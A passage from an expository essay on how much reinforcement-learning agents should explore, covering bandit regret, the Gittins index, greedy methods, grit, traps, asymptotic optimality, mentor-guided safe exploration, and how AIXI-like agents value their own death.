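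A setting that is best on average is therefore best in one particular environment, which depends on the weights. Averaging doesn't remove the dependence on the environment, because choosing the weights amounts to choosing an environment. Equal weights on every way of attaching rewards to histories give an environment in which each reward is a coin toss. The dogmatic prior gives one in which leaving P almost always ends in disaster.

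### Why the best epsilon can lie in the middle

Alexander and colleagues call a policy a strict local maximum if it scores higher on an average over environments than every slightly different policy. Such a policy must be deterministic.

The proof changes the policy in one situation only. Suppose that after some history, a policy tries an unfamiliar machine with probability 0.07 and otherwise pulls the familiar one. Two copies differ from it only in that, after this history, one tries the unfamiliar machine with probability 0.06 and the other with probability 0.08. The original is an equal mixture of the copies, so its score is halfway between theirs, and at least one copy scores at least as high as the original. The same argument works for any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Because the change can be as small as we like, the original isn't a strict local maximum. A random policy can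 tie for the best score, but it can't be the only best one. Alexander and colleagues conclude that agents gain nothing from expensive sources of true randomness.

The proof depends on changing the agent's behaviour in just one situation, whereas changing epsilon changes it in every situation at once. The proof is therefore compatible with designers often finding that some intermediate value of epsilon works best.

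For example, suppose an agent has 100 pulls and two machines. It knows that one machine always pays 0.5. The other always pays 1 or always pays 0, with equal probability, and the agent's initial estimate for it is zero. These are the expected totals for epsilon-greedy agents with different values of ε, and for one other rule:

| Rule | If the unknown machine pays 1 | If it pays 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
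| ε = 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| ε = 0.02 | 68.4 | 49.5 | 59.0 |
| ε = 0.14 | 90.4 | 46.5 | 68.4 |
| ε = 0.5 | 86.5 | 37.5 | 62.0 |
| ε = 1 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| Try the unknown machine once, then keep the better one | 100 | 49.5 | 74.8 |

The best epsilon is about 0.14, a compromise between the high epsilon the agent needs before it has tried the unknown machine and the epsilon of zero it needs afterwards. The rule in the last row is deterministic and beats every value of epsilon, because it can change its behavior once the agent has tried the machine. An intermediate best setting can therefore be a sign that the family of policies is too narrow, and that the designer could do better by letting exploration depend on what the agent has seen. A designer may still have good reason to use a single number, because it is easy to tune and because in a complicated environment nobody may know how to write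 down the deterministic policy that would beat it.

### What designers know

Designers could reply, as they could to the buddy environments, that they never face all computable environments. Someone who builds an agent to sort parcels knows that parcels don't change weight when the agent looks at them, and that dropping one is bad but not catastrophic. Wolpert and Macready would accept this. They show that a method's average performance depends on how closely it matches the distribution of problems, and use this to explain why many methods work well in practice. Decades of research on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities, have presumably produced methods that suit the kinds of map researchers care about.

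The reply is good if the knowledge bears on the setting in question. In the example with two machines, the designer needs to know how likely the unknown machine is to pay 1. The best epsilon is 0.2 if it is certain to, 0.14 at even odds, and about 0.06 if the chance is one in ten. Below roughly one in fifty, the agent shouldn't explore at all. But a rough idea of how often unfamiliar things turn out well gets most of the available benefit here. If the chance is one in ten and the designer assumes even odds, setting epsilon to 0.14, the agent earns 50.9 on average instead of 52.0.

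Misjudging the probability of A can matter more with the door, because the best setting jumps from 0 to 1 when that probability passes 0.37. If the designer thinks the probability is 0.5 and it is really 0.1, the agent will open the door and average 2.7 instead of 10. A designer whose estimate is far from 0.37 can be wrong by a lot and still choose the right setting, but one whose estimate is close to it can't be confident whether 0 or 1 is better.

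It also matters where the knowledge comes from. A general belief that the world is simple is, as Wolpert argues, itself an assumption about the weights, and the dogmatic prior shows how much can depend on the language used to measure simplicity. Knowledge from a record of similar environments relies on new environments resembling the old ones, which is a reasonable assumption for parcels but a weaker one for an agent that will be used somewhere new.

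The exact weights matter much less when the designer knows that the agent can undo every mistake. Leike and Hutter note that even a dogmatic prior does no lasting harm in environments like those in Hutter's result from the previous section, where the agent sees the current state and can undo every mistake, provided it looks further and further ahead as the run goes on. The designer can then be wrong about almost everything else without lasting harm, as long as the agent runs for long enough.

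## How much should an agent explore when mistakes are cheap?

Bandit problems are among the simplest environments in which an agent can recover from every mistake. The agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, without knowing their average payoffs, and sees only the payoff of the arm it pulls. Pulling a bad arm lowers the reward on that step, but all the arms are still available on the next. The next section covers traps, where a single mistake can be permanent. With two arms, we can work out how the best amount of exploration depends on the environment.

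### Exploring first, then committing

Suppose an agent chooses between two arms for T steps, and one arm's average reward is D higher than the other's. The agent pulls each arm m times, where m is its setting, then pulls the arm with the higher average so far for the remaining T − 2m steps. Each reward is the arm's true average plus unit-scale noise, meaning that large deviations are about as rare as under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, or rarer.

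While exploring, the agent pulls the worse arm m times and loses D each time, or mD in total. If it then commits to the worse arm, it also loses D on each of the remaining T − 2m steps. So we need the probability that it commits to the worse arm.

This happens only if noise shifts the difference between the two averages by at least D. Averaging over m pulls reduces the variance of the noise to 1/m, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2/m. Lattimore and Szepesvari, in *Bandit Algorithms*, show that if noise of this kind has variance σ², it exceeds D with probability at most exp(−D²/2σ²). For any positive number λ, the noise exceeds D exactly when exp(λ × noise) exceeds exp(λD). The probability that a positive quantity exceeds a threshold is at most its average divided by the threshold, and the average here is at most exp(λ²σ²/2). Choosing λ = D/σ² gives the tightest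 bound. With σ² = 2/m, the probability is at most exp(−mD²/4), so

regret ≤ mD + (T − 2m) D exp(−mD²/4).

The first term rises with m and the second falls. If exploration takes up only a small part of the run, we can replace T − 2m with T. Setting the derivative to zero then gives the value of m at which one more trial of each arm costs as much as it saves:

m = (4/D²) ln(TD²/4).

With T = 10,000 and rounding up, the best m is 104 when D is 0.5 and 1,288 when D is 0.1. The number of trials needed to tell two noisy averages apart is proportional to 1/D², so the agent spends about 2% of the run exploring in the first environment and about 26% in the second. The table shows what happens if the designer swaps the two settings, and gives the exact expected regret for normally distributed noise.

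| Trials per arm | Bound, D = 0.5 | Exact, D = 0.5 | Bound, D = 0.1 | Exact, D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 59 | 53 | 765 | 241 |
| 1,288 | 644 | 644 | 158 | 133 |

The bound overestimates the chance of committing to the wrong arm, so it overstates the danger of exploring too little. Minimising the exact regret instead gives about 70 trials per arm when D is 0.5 and about 660 when D is 0.1. These settings still differ greatly, and swapping them raises the regret from 43 to 330 when D is 0.5 and from 96 to 280 when D is 0.1.

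The horizon T affects the best m less than the gap D does. When D = 0.5, reducing T from 10,000 to 1,000 lowers the best m from 104 to 67, because the agent has less time to benefit from what it learns.

The best amount of exploration is low when the arms are almost equal, higher when they differ by a modest amount, and low again when the difference is obvious. When the gap D is below 2/√T, which is 0.02 for T = 10,000, the formula for m gives a negative number. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that the agent can then pick an arm at random, since even the wrong arm gives almost as much reward. The agent's expected regret is TD/2, which is less than 100 for T = 10,000.

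Committing also has a drawback, because the agent then ignores all later evidence. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, prove that any explore-then-commit strategy is suboptimal, whether or not the agent knows the gap. For such strategies, *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) puts the lowest possible long-run regret at about ln(T)/D if the agent knows the gap and four times that if it doesn't. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) adds a second round of exploration, since the rejected arm may still be better. With two arms, this lowers the long-run regret to the minimum that any strategy can achieve.

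### What a pull is worth

If the designer has a prior for each arm, we can calculate exactly how much the information from a pull is worth. John Gittins showed how to do this in the 1970s for agents that discount the future. Such an agent values a reward t steps away at γᵗ times the same reward now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. An agent with a γ of 0.9 looks about 10 steps ahead, and one with a γ of 0.99 looks about 100.

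The Gittins index of an arm is the sure payment per step at which the agent would be indifferent between taking the payment forever and pulling the arm at least once, with the freedom to switch to the payment later. Gittins proved that always pulling the arm with the highest index maximises the expected discounted reward, provided the arms are independent and each one changes only when pulled.

Consider the unfamiliar machine from the previous section, which always pays 1 or always pays 0. Suppose it pays 1 with probability p, and call the sure payment λ. Taking the payment forever is worth λ/(1 − γ). If the agent pulls the machine and gets 1, it stays there and collects 1/(1 − γ) in total. If it gets 0, it takes the payment from the next step on, which is worth γλ/(1 − γ). The agent is indifferent when

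λ = p + (1 − p)γλ, or λ = p / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

| Discount factor | Index if p = 0.5 | Index if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The difference between the index and the average payoff p is the value of the information. It is zero for an agent that cares only about the present step, so that agent should choose the machine with the highest average payoff. If p is 0.1 and a familiar machine pays 0.5, the agent should try the unfamiliar one when γ is above 0.89, or when it looks at least 9 steps ahead. Two agents with the same evidence and prior can therefore be right to explore by different amounts.

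The optimal policy can stop exploring before the agent is certain which arm is better. When payoffs are noisy, an agent that follows the index can settle permanently on the worse arm after bad luck with the better one. By then, the agent would give up more payoff by exploring further than it could expect to gain in discounted future payoffs.

### When payoffs change

Gittins's theorem doesn't hold if arms change while the agent leaves them alone. Suppose the familiar machine always pays 0.5, and the other one pays either 1 or 0, with a 1% chance of switching between them on each step. An agent that tries the second machine and gets 0 should go back to the familiar one, but its evidence about the second machine gradually goes out of date. After 14 steps, the second machine has a 12% chance of paying 1, and this chance keeps rising towards 50%.

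If the agent never tries the second machine again, it earns 0.5 per step. If it checks on every 14th step and stays with the machine while it pays 1, it earns about 0.715 per step in the long run, the most possible with any fixed interval. If the machine switches a tenth as often, the best interval is about 45 steps. The best interval grows roughly with the square root of the average time between switches, so the agent should check less often in a more stable world and stop checking only if nothing changes.

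Exploring at a constant rate makes sense in a changing environment but is wasteful in a fixed one. An epsilon-greedy agent with epsilon at 0.1 pulls the worse of two arms on at least 5% of steps, however long it runs. If the arms' average payoffs differ by 0.5 and never change, its regret over 10,000 steps is about 250, compared with about 43 for the best explore-then-commit agent.

### When greed is enough

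A purely greedy agent can settle on the worse arm after two pulls. Lecture slides from Harvard describe two arms that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.4, and otherwise give 0. The agent tries each arm once. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the better arm gives 0 and the worse arm gives 1. The worse arm's average then stays above zero, so the agent never tries the better arm again and loses an average of 0.2 per step. This case alone makes the expected regret at least 0.032 per step, or about 320 over 10,000 steps.

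Designers sometimes get a greedy agent to explore by giving it high initial estimates, so that untried actions look attractive. *Exploration and Exploitation* warns that this can fail when payoffs are noisy, because a good action may get a low estimate by chance and never be tried again. But greedy agents do well in some environments even without high initial estimates.

One such case is an environment with many arms. Mohsen Bayati and co-authors showed in 2020 that greedy methods can do very well when the number of arms is at least about the square root of the horizon (for example, 100 arms for 10,000 steps). In their simulations, a greedy agent beat agents that explored deliberately. They also proved that if rewards are 0 or 1 and a greedy agent considers only a random sample of the arms, its regret grows at the slowest possible rate, up to logarithmic factors.

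For example, suppose there are 100 arms whose probabilities of paying 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The greedy agent tries each arm once, picks one that paid, and stays with it until it fails. It then moves to another that has never failed. About five of the 100 arms would pay on each of their first 20 pulls, and arms that do so have an average success rate of about 95%. The agent may abandon an excellent arm after one unlucky pull, but several others are nearly as good, whereas an agent with two arms has only one alternative. Greed would be much riskier if only one of the 100 arms were any good, so the result depends on the prior.

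Greed can also work when the agent sees some information, called the context, before each choice. Hamsa Bastani, Bayati and Khashayar Khosravi studied this case, partly because deliberate exploration can be unethical in medicine. Suppose an agent chooses between two drugs for each patient, and the better drug depends on the patient's age. If early results lead the agent to underrate drug A, it may still prescribe A to patients of the ages that A seems to suit best, and their results will correct its estimate. Bastani and colleagues proved that a greedy agent's regret grows at the slowest possible rate when there are two arms, payoffs depend linearly on the context, and the contexts vary enough. If the patients were all the same age, this would be an ordinary two-armed bandit problem, and a greedy agent could again keep choosing the worse drug.

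Aleksandrs Slivkins, Yunzong Xu and Shiliang Zuo gave a general condition in 2025. They assume that the agent has a finite list of possible payoff tables, one of which is true. Greed succeeds in the long run exactly when the average payoff of each inferior arm is enough, by itself, to show that the arm is inferior. Suppose the agent knows that one of these two tables is true:

- In table X, arm 1 pays 0.5 on average and arm 2 pays 0.8.
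- In table Y, arm 1 pays 0.5 on average and arm 2 pays 0.3.

If table X is true but early bad luck makes table Y look more likely, the greedy agent will pull arm 1. It can keep pulling arm 1 forever without learning which table is true, because arm 1 pays the same in both. If arm 1 paid 0.4 in table X instead, its payoffs would eventually rule out table Y, and the agent would switch to arm 2.

Slivkins and colleagues also found that when the condition holds, almost any reasonable algorithm succeeds. This makes the greedy algorithm's success less impressive, because in such an environment the agent learns what it needs to know whatever it does. The result concerns only whether average regret per step eventually vanishes, so an agent that explores might still learn much faster.

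Goals that keep changing can also make an agent explore enough. Dimitrakakis (2012), in *Sparse reward processes*, studied agents in an environment that stays the same while the goal changes between stages. The agent learns the new goal at the start of each stage but has to find out for itself how its actions affect the environment. Dimitrakakis compared a greedy agent with agents that explore in randomly generated environments, averaging the results across 1,000 runs.

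When chance picked the goals, the greedy agent did about as well as the others, because pursuing those goals kept taking it to different parts of the environment. When an adversary picked the goals for which the agent's mistaken estimates would lead to the largest losses, the greedy agent's regret grew in proportion to the number of stages, while the exploring agents' regret grew slowly. Dimitrakakis also considered a two-stage game with no reward in the first stage. He argued that the agent should spend that stage gathering as much information as possible, because this minimises a bound on its expected loss against an adversary in the second. So curiosity matters most if future goals may depend on something the agent has had no reason to look at.

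### Favouring one arm

A company testing new strategies might want to be especially sure of losing little if its existing strategy turns out to be best. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, works out how much more the company could then lose if another strategy is best. An agent's worst-case regret for an arm is the most it could lose, in any environment, compared with always pulling that arm. With two arms and a horizon of T, the product of the two worst-case regrets must be at least some constant times T.

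Ignoring constants, an agent could have a worst-case regret of 100 on each of two arms over 10,000 steps. Reducing the worst-case regret on the first arm to 10 raises it to 1,000 on the second. Reducing it to 1 on the first raises it to 10,000 on the second, so the agent could lose almost everything there was to gain. The constants in Lattimore's proofs are large, so these figures show how the trade-off scales but don't predict actual losses.

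An agent learns about an arm only by pulling it. Suppose the agent must lose no more than 10 when the first arm is best. If the second arm is worse by 0.1, the agent can pull it only about 100 times. But detecting a difference of 0.1 in noisy payoffs takes at least about 100 pulls. An agent that gives up on the second arm this quickly will often do so even when that arm is better by 0.1. It then loses 0.1 on nearly every step, or about 1,000 over 10,000 steps.

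If an agent's worst-case regret on one of K arms is B, its worst-case regret on some other arm is about TK/B or more, where T is the number of steps. Lattimore contrasts this with a setting in which the agent sees every option's payoff after each step, including those it didn't choose. In that setting, the agent can keep its regret on one option small and constant while adding little to its regret on the others. The large increase in regret in bandit problems therefore comes from the need to explore.

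Lattimore also gives an algorithm that achieves any point on this frontier, up to a constant factor. It pulls the arm with the highest score, which is the arm's average payoff so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent pulls it more, minus a fixed handicap. To aim for worst-case regrets of 10 and 1,000 for the first and second arms over 10,000 steps, the designer sets their handicaps at 0.001 and 0.1. The second arm's bonus disappears after 100 pulls. These settings control how strongly the agent tends to favor a familiar option, and the best setting depends on how likely that option is to be the best one.

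*Causal Bandits* (2024) finds a similar trade-off between kinds of environment. In the environments it classes as benign, an agent can achieve lower regret by using an extra variable that it observes after each action. But unless the agent accepts regret proportional to the horizon in arbitrary environments, the product of its worst-case regret in benign environments and its worst-case regret in arbitrary ones must be at least a constant times the number of actions times the horizon. Relying on the environment being benign can therefore increase an agent's regret when it is not.

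The best amount of exploration can also depend on the designer's goal. *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification* (2021) studies an algorithm with one adjustable parameter and finds that no single value is optimal both for collecting reward along the way and for identifying the best arm at the end. A clinic that only wants to treat its current patients well should experiment less than one that also wants to recommend a treatment to other clinics.

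### Grit

So far, an arm's average payoff has not depended on how long the agent has pulled it. With a skill or a new technology, the payoff may come only after long effort, so the agent has to decide when to give up. *A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends* (Blum, Diana and colleagues, 2025) models this as a bandit problem with two arms. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (Ravichandran, 2026) takes up the same problem. A stable arm yields 1 per step. A "striving" arm yields nothing until the agent has spent θ steps on it, and then its payoff rises by α per step. The agent doesn't know θ and has to guess α. Blum and colleagues treat a higher guess of α as more grit.

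An arm's payoff depends only on how long the agent has spent on it, so the agent loses nothing by striving first. Its only decision is the step s at which it gives up and moves to the stable arm for the remaining T − s steps. Blum and colleagues assume that it wants the highest guaranteed ratio between what it earns and the most it could have earned. Two cases determine this ratio:

- If the striving arm never pays, the agent earns T − s and could have earned T.
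- If the striving arm would have started to pay just after the agent gave up, the agent earns T − s and could have earned α(T − s)²/2, using its guess for α.

Giving up later lowers the ratio in the first case and raises it in the second, so the best s makes the two equal. This gives

s = T − √(2T/α).

With a horizon of 200 steps, an agent that guesses a slope of 0.25 gives up at step 160. One that guesses 1 gives up at step 180, and one that guesses 4 gives up at step 190. If the true slope is 1, they earn the following amounts:

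| Payoff starts after | Low grit (gives up at 160) | Accurate guess (180) | High grit (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 steps | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 170 steps | 40 | 450 | 450 |
| 185 steps | 40 | 20 | 112.5 |
| 195 steps | 40 | 20 | 10 |

More grit helps if the payoff starts after the less gritty agent has given up and before the grittier one does. It hurts if the payoff starts after both have given up, because the grittier agent has less time left on the stable arm. Blum and colleagues note that in the third row, the high-grit agent beats even the agent that guessed the slope correctly. But its persistence recovered only part of what it had already lost. An agent that never strived would have earned 200, so all three agents would have done better with no grit.

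All three agents strive for at least 80% of the run because the criterion doesn't depend on how likely the payoff is. The same criterion guarantees the accurate agent only 20 out of 200, a tenth of what it could have earned. Blum and colleagues also consider an agent that has a prior for when the payoff will start and maximises its expected reward. With a bell-shaped prior centred on step 25, a more uncertain agent strives for longer, although the effect levels off. If the payoff hasn't started by the expected date, a more uncertain agent has less reason to conclude that it never will.

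Effort often uses up resources as well as delaying reward. In another version of the model, the agent loses 1 on each unsuccessful step of striving and can never go into debt, so it has to spend half its time on the stable arm to cover what it loses by striving. With a horizon of 200 and a slope of 1, it still gives up at step 180, but it has spent only 90 of those steps striving. If a benefactor refunds the losses, the agent can strive for all 180 steps. If the payoff never comes, the agent ends up with 20 in both cases.

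Blum and colleagues therefore argue that financial support is a better way to encourage exploration than urging people to be grittier, because more grit lowers what they earn if the attempt fails. The support costs the agent nothing, but the benefactor loses up to 180 on an attempt that never succeeds. Whether it is worth paying for depends on how often such attempts succeed, which the model based on guaranteed ratios does not include.

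## How much should an agent explore when mistakes cannot be undone?

In a bandit problem, the agent can always go back to an arm it has abandoned. Ergodicity generalizes this assumption to environments where, from any state, some policy reaches any other state with probability 1. A trap is a state that the agent can't leave and from which it can't get good reward, so an environment with traps isn't ergodic. Most learning theory assumes there are no traps. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that learning by trial and error works only where no mistake is catastrophic.

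Traps change how the horizon affects exploration. Suppose a safe path pays 1 per step. Each untried action has a 1% chance of leading somewhere that pays 3 per step for the rest of the run, and a probability q of ending the run with no further reward. Otherwise it pays nothing for one step and the agent returns to the path. With R steps left, trying such an action raises the expected reward if

R(0.02 − q) > 0.99 − q.

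If no action is fatal, the agent should explore whenever it has at least 50 steps left. If 1% of untried actions are fatal, it needs at least 99 steps, and if 1.9% are fatal, it needs 972. At 2% or above, it should never explore, however many steps are left. A longer horizon favours exploration in a bandit problem, but here it also increases the future reward the agent loses if an action is fatal.

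A designer seldom knows these percentages. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which. No learner can guarantee high reward there. Some researchers have therefore asked for a weaker guarantee, that the agent eventually does as well as it can from whatever situation its actions have led to.

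### Acting optimally in the end

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) uses two versions of this guarantee, which Lattimore and Hutter defined in 2011. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, later rewards count for less, and values are scaled so that 1 means the maximum reward on every future step. After any history, the agent's shortfall is the value of the best policy from that point on minus the value of its own policy.

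- An agent is **strongly asymptotically optimal** if, in every computable environment, its shortfall goes to zero with probability 1.
- It is **weakly asymptotically optimal** if, in every computable environment, the average of its shortfalls so far goes to zero with probability 1.

For example, take two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Suppose an agent pulls the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better arm at all others. It makes only 20 bad pulls in a million steps, so its average shortfall goes to zero. But the shortfall returns to the same size before every bad pull, so the agent meets only the weak standard in this environment. If it instead pulled the worse arm at random, with a probability that fell to zero, it would meet the strong standard. No deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in every computable environment. Randomness doesn't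 improve an agent's average performance over environments, but it is necessary for strong optimality in all of them because it lets the agent keep exploring forever while the chance of exploring on any given step goes to zero.

Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from where it is now, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal if nothing it could do would earn more. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of an agent that destroys itself on the first step and gets a reward of 0 from then on, which makes it useless even though it meets the strong standard.

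### Three agents that learn in any computable environment

Simple exploration rules don't meet even the weak standard. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t may never learn about something it can observe only at increasingly rare moments. Three Bayesian agents that are more elaborate do better.

**Thompson sampling** picks one environment at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts optimally for that environment for a while before picking again. The true environment always keeps some probability, so the agent keeps picking it. If the agent expects more reward in a false environment, it will eventually pick that one, act on it and discover that the reward isn't there. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, prove that the expected shortfall from optimal reward goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues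 classify the agent as weakly optimal.

BayesExp usually takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. But whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, it explores for a while to gather as much information as it can (*AIXIjs*, 2017). It measures learning by how much it expects its probabilities for the different environments to change. The threshold falls towards zero, so the agent never permanently stops exploring while there is something to learn. With a suitable prior, there is only a finite amount of information to gain, so these periods of exploration become rarer and the agent is weakly optimal.

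Inq, the agent in Cohen and colleagues' 2019 paper, is strongly optimal. It considers "expeditions" of every length, each planned to gain as much information as possible. On each step, it takes the next action of a given m-step expedition with a probability that rises with the expected information, up to a cap of 1/(m²(m + 1)). The agent draws again on every step, so it finishes a five-step expedition only if it chooses that expedition five times in a row. If it committed to long expeditions in advance, its value would drop sharply each time it started one.

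The result for Inq requires a bounded horizon, meaning the agent doesn't become more far-sighted as it ages. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next 459 steps always carry 99% of the remaining weight. If the reward at step t instead has a weight of 1/t², an agent at step 1,000 has to look about 99,000 steps ahead to cover 99%, and this distance keeps growing. The horizon might then grow faster than Inq can learn to predict that far ahead. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in every computable environment. Leike and colleagues' result for Thompson sampling only requires the weights to have a finite sum. Inq also cannot be computed, and neither can any other policy that is strongly optimal in all computable environments.

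None of this bounds regret, which counts losses from the start of the run. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling's average regret per step goes to zero if the agent can recover from its mistakes and the discounting meets some mild conditions. Without recovery, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, regret can grow in proportion to the length of the run even for an agent that knows the environment and maximises discounted reward. Suppose such an agent can take 2 now and nothing afterwards, or 1 on every step. If its discount factor is below 0.5, its short horizon will lead it into the trap of taking the 2, even though it has no need to explore, and after 1,000 steps it will have earned 998 less than it could have.

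### Why a strongly optimal agent must try everything

Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for any event that could happen to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, including its destruction, the agent will with probability 1 either make the event happen or reach a point after which the event is inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring and, each time, a fixed plan of k steps would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability. The theorem relies on the No Heaven assumption, which is that the agent's value never approaches 1 in the true environment, so near-maximal reward forever is not available.

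The proof relies on showing that the agent has to try everything again and again. Suppose the agent can always press a button, and each press has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent.

1. Suppose the agent presses the button n times and then never again.
2. Imagine a second environment, which behaves exactly like the true one until the agent has pressed the button n + 1 times. After that it pays the maximum reward forever.
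3. The agent never makes that extra press, so it has the same experiences in both environments and acts the same way. By the No Heaven assumption, its value stays below 1 by some margin.
4. In the second environment, pressing the button once more would give a value of 1. The agent's shortfall there never goes to zero, although the environment is computable, so the agent isn't strongly optimal after all.

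A strongly optimal agent must therefore press the button infinitely often. It has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 presses and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving 10,000. The same argument applies to any plan with a fixed number of steps. This argument resembles the one from buddy environments, since both use an environment that differs from the true one only after an action the agent doesn't take.

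The No Heaven assumption matters because an agent that already gets nearly the maximum reward has nothing to gain from the button. But Cohen and colleagues note that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything whether or not the assumption holds.

For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only events that have an opportunity to occur on a positive share of steps. This includes pressing a button that works on every hundredth step, but not one that works only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because the agent could ignore that button without affecting its long-run average.

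Cohen and colleagues describe an agent as "incapacitated" if its own destruction becomes inaccessible. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its normal capacity before it became unable to destroy itself. This is the least convincing part of their interpretation. An agent that builds a permanent railing around the only cliff can no longer fall off it, but few people would call that agent incapacitated.

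### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem gives no timescale for the agent's destruction. A simpler agent might explore with probability 1/t at step t. If one exploratory action in a million is fatal, this agent will eventually die with probability 1, but the chance that it has died reaches one half only after roughly 2^1,000,000 steps. If one exploratory action in five is fatal, the chance passes one half at step 15. The theorem holds however rare traps are, but the danger to an agent with a finite life depends on how common they are.

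The theorem also assumes that the agent must perform well in every computable environment, including those where the next press of a dangerous button brings permanent bliss. A designer who can rule these out has no reason to want an agent that allows for them. Cohen and colleagues defend the broad collection of environments because an advanced agent in the real world won't face a small system whose state it can fully observe, so results for such systems would be little comfort. But they don't recommend asymptotic optimality. One of them wondered as a child whether he would be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't think it likely and never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. He was surely right not to try, even though this meant giving up on asymptotic optimality.

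AIXI, whose prior favours simple environments, isn't asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayesian agent that considers far fewer environments. The agent can take a safe action that always pays 0.5, or a second action that pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. Its prior gives probability one half to the second action never paying, and most of the other half to it starting to pay early. The discount factor is 0.9. On the first step, trying the second action and returning to the safe one if it fails has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking the safe action. But if the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever pay is then 1/103. Another try is worth at most about 0.46, which is less than the safe action's 0.5, so the agent never tries again.

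If the payoff was due to start at step 101, the agent will never receive it. The agent stopped exploring because its prior made a late start unlikely, and a different prior could have kept it exploring for longer. The theorem shows that a guarantee of eventually learning to act optimally in every environment conflicts with staying alive. Without that guarantee, the right amount of exploration depends on what the designer believes about the environment, so the theorem gives no best level of exploration for dangerous environments.

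### Leaving exploration to a mentor

An agent can also learn from someone who already knows where the dangers are. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. On some steps it lets a mentor choose the action, and on all others it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. The probability that it defers to the mentor depends on how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's behavior from watching the mentor over periods of various lengths.

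Cohen and colleagues prove two results for agents with bounded horizons. First, the probability that Mentee hands over to the mentor goes to zero, because there is only a finite amount to learn. Second, in the long run, Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's. Mentee can also do better than the mentor, because it learns what the mentor's actions lead to and can choose different ones.

Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 0.2 chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 on every later step. An agent that entered five new cells blindly would have about a one in three chance of avoiding every trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. The three curious agents, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, explored until they fell into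 traps. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than those agents and the mentor, and it handed over control on only about 6.7% of steps.

Cohen and colleagues had tested the same three agents the year before on grids without traps. The agents performed about equally well on a 10 × 10 grid, but on a 20 × 20 grid Inq and BayesExp beat Thompson sampling because they always sought out unvisited cells. That habit became harmful once traps were added. Mentee's win is weaker evidence for its particular rule about when to ask, because its mentor knew where the traps were and the other agents had no such help. The comparison also left out a Bayesian agent that only maximises expected reward, which might have survived by staying put.

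Mentee's guarantee has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality, because it compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's current state. Mentee explores safely if the mentor is safe, but it could still enter a trap while pursuing reward, and the mentor would do no better from inside the trap. Plaut and colleagues remove this weakness by defining regret as the difference between what the agent earns and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. Regret then includes the full loss from entering a trap that the mentor would have avoided. Their agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations and otherwise mostly follows a standard learning algorithm. Both its average regret per step and the rate at which it asks for help go to zero as the horizon grows.

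To get this result, they assume that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the agent can apply what it learned in one state to similar states. The second assumption matters because there can be infinitely many states, so the agent may never see the same one twice. An earlier method by Vanessa Kosoy lets the agent take an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there, so it only works when the number of states is finite. But Kosoy's agent can learn to act optimally even if the mentor doesn't, as long as the mentor only takes safe actions and sometimes picks the best one.

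Help is less useful in complicated environments. If similarity between states has n dimensions, Plaut and colleagues' bound on regret grows with the horizon T as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, over a million steps this allows an average regret per step of about 0.03 with one dimension and about 0.53 with ten. The guarantee also requires a mentor who knows what to do, and a truly new environment may not have one.

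### How an agent values its own death

An agent's caution also depends on how it values its own death, and a designer can set this value without meaning to. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so the probabilities AIXI gives to the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing part as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. For example, if the probabilities add up to 0.9, the estimate is 0.1.

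They prove that a reward-maximising agent then behaves as if death led to a state that gives 0 reward forever. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if all rewards are positive, and seeks death as soon as it can if all rewards are negative.

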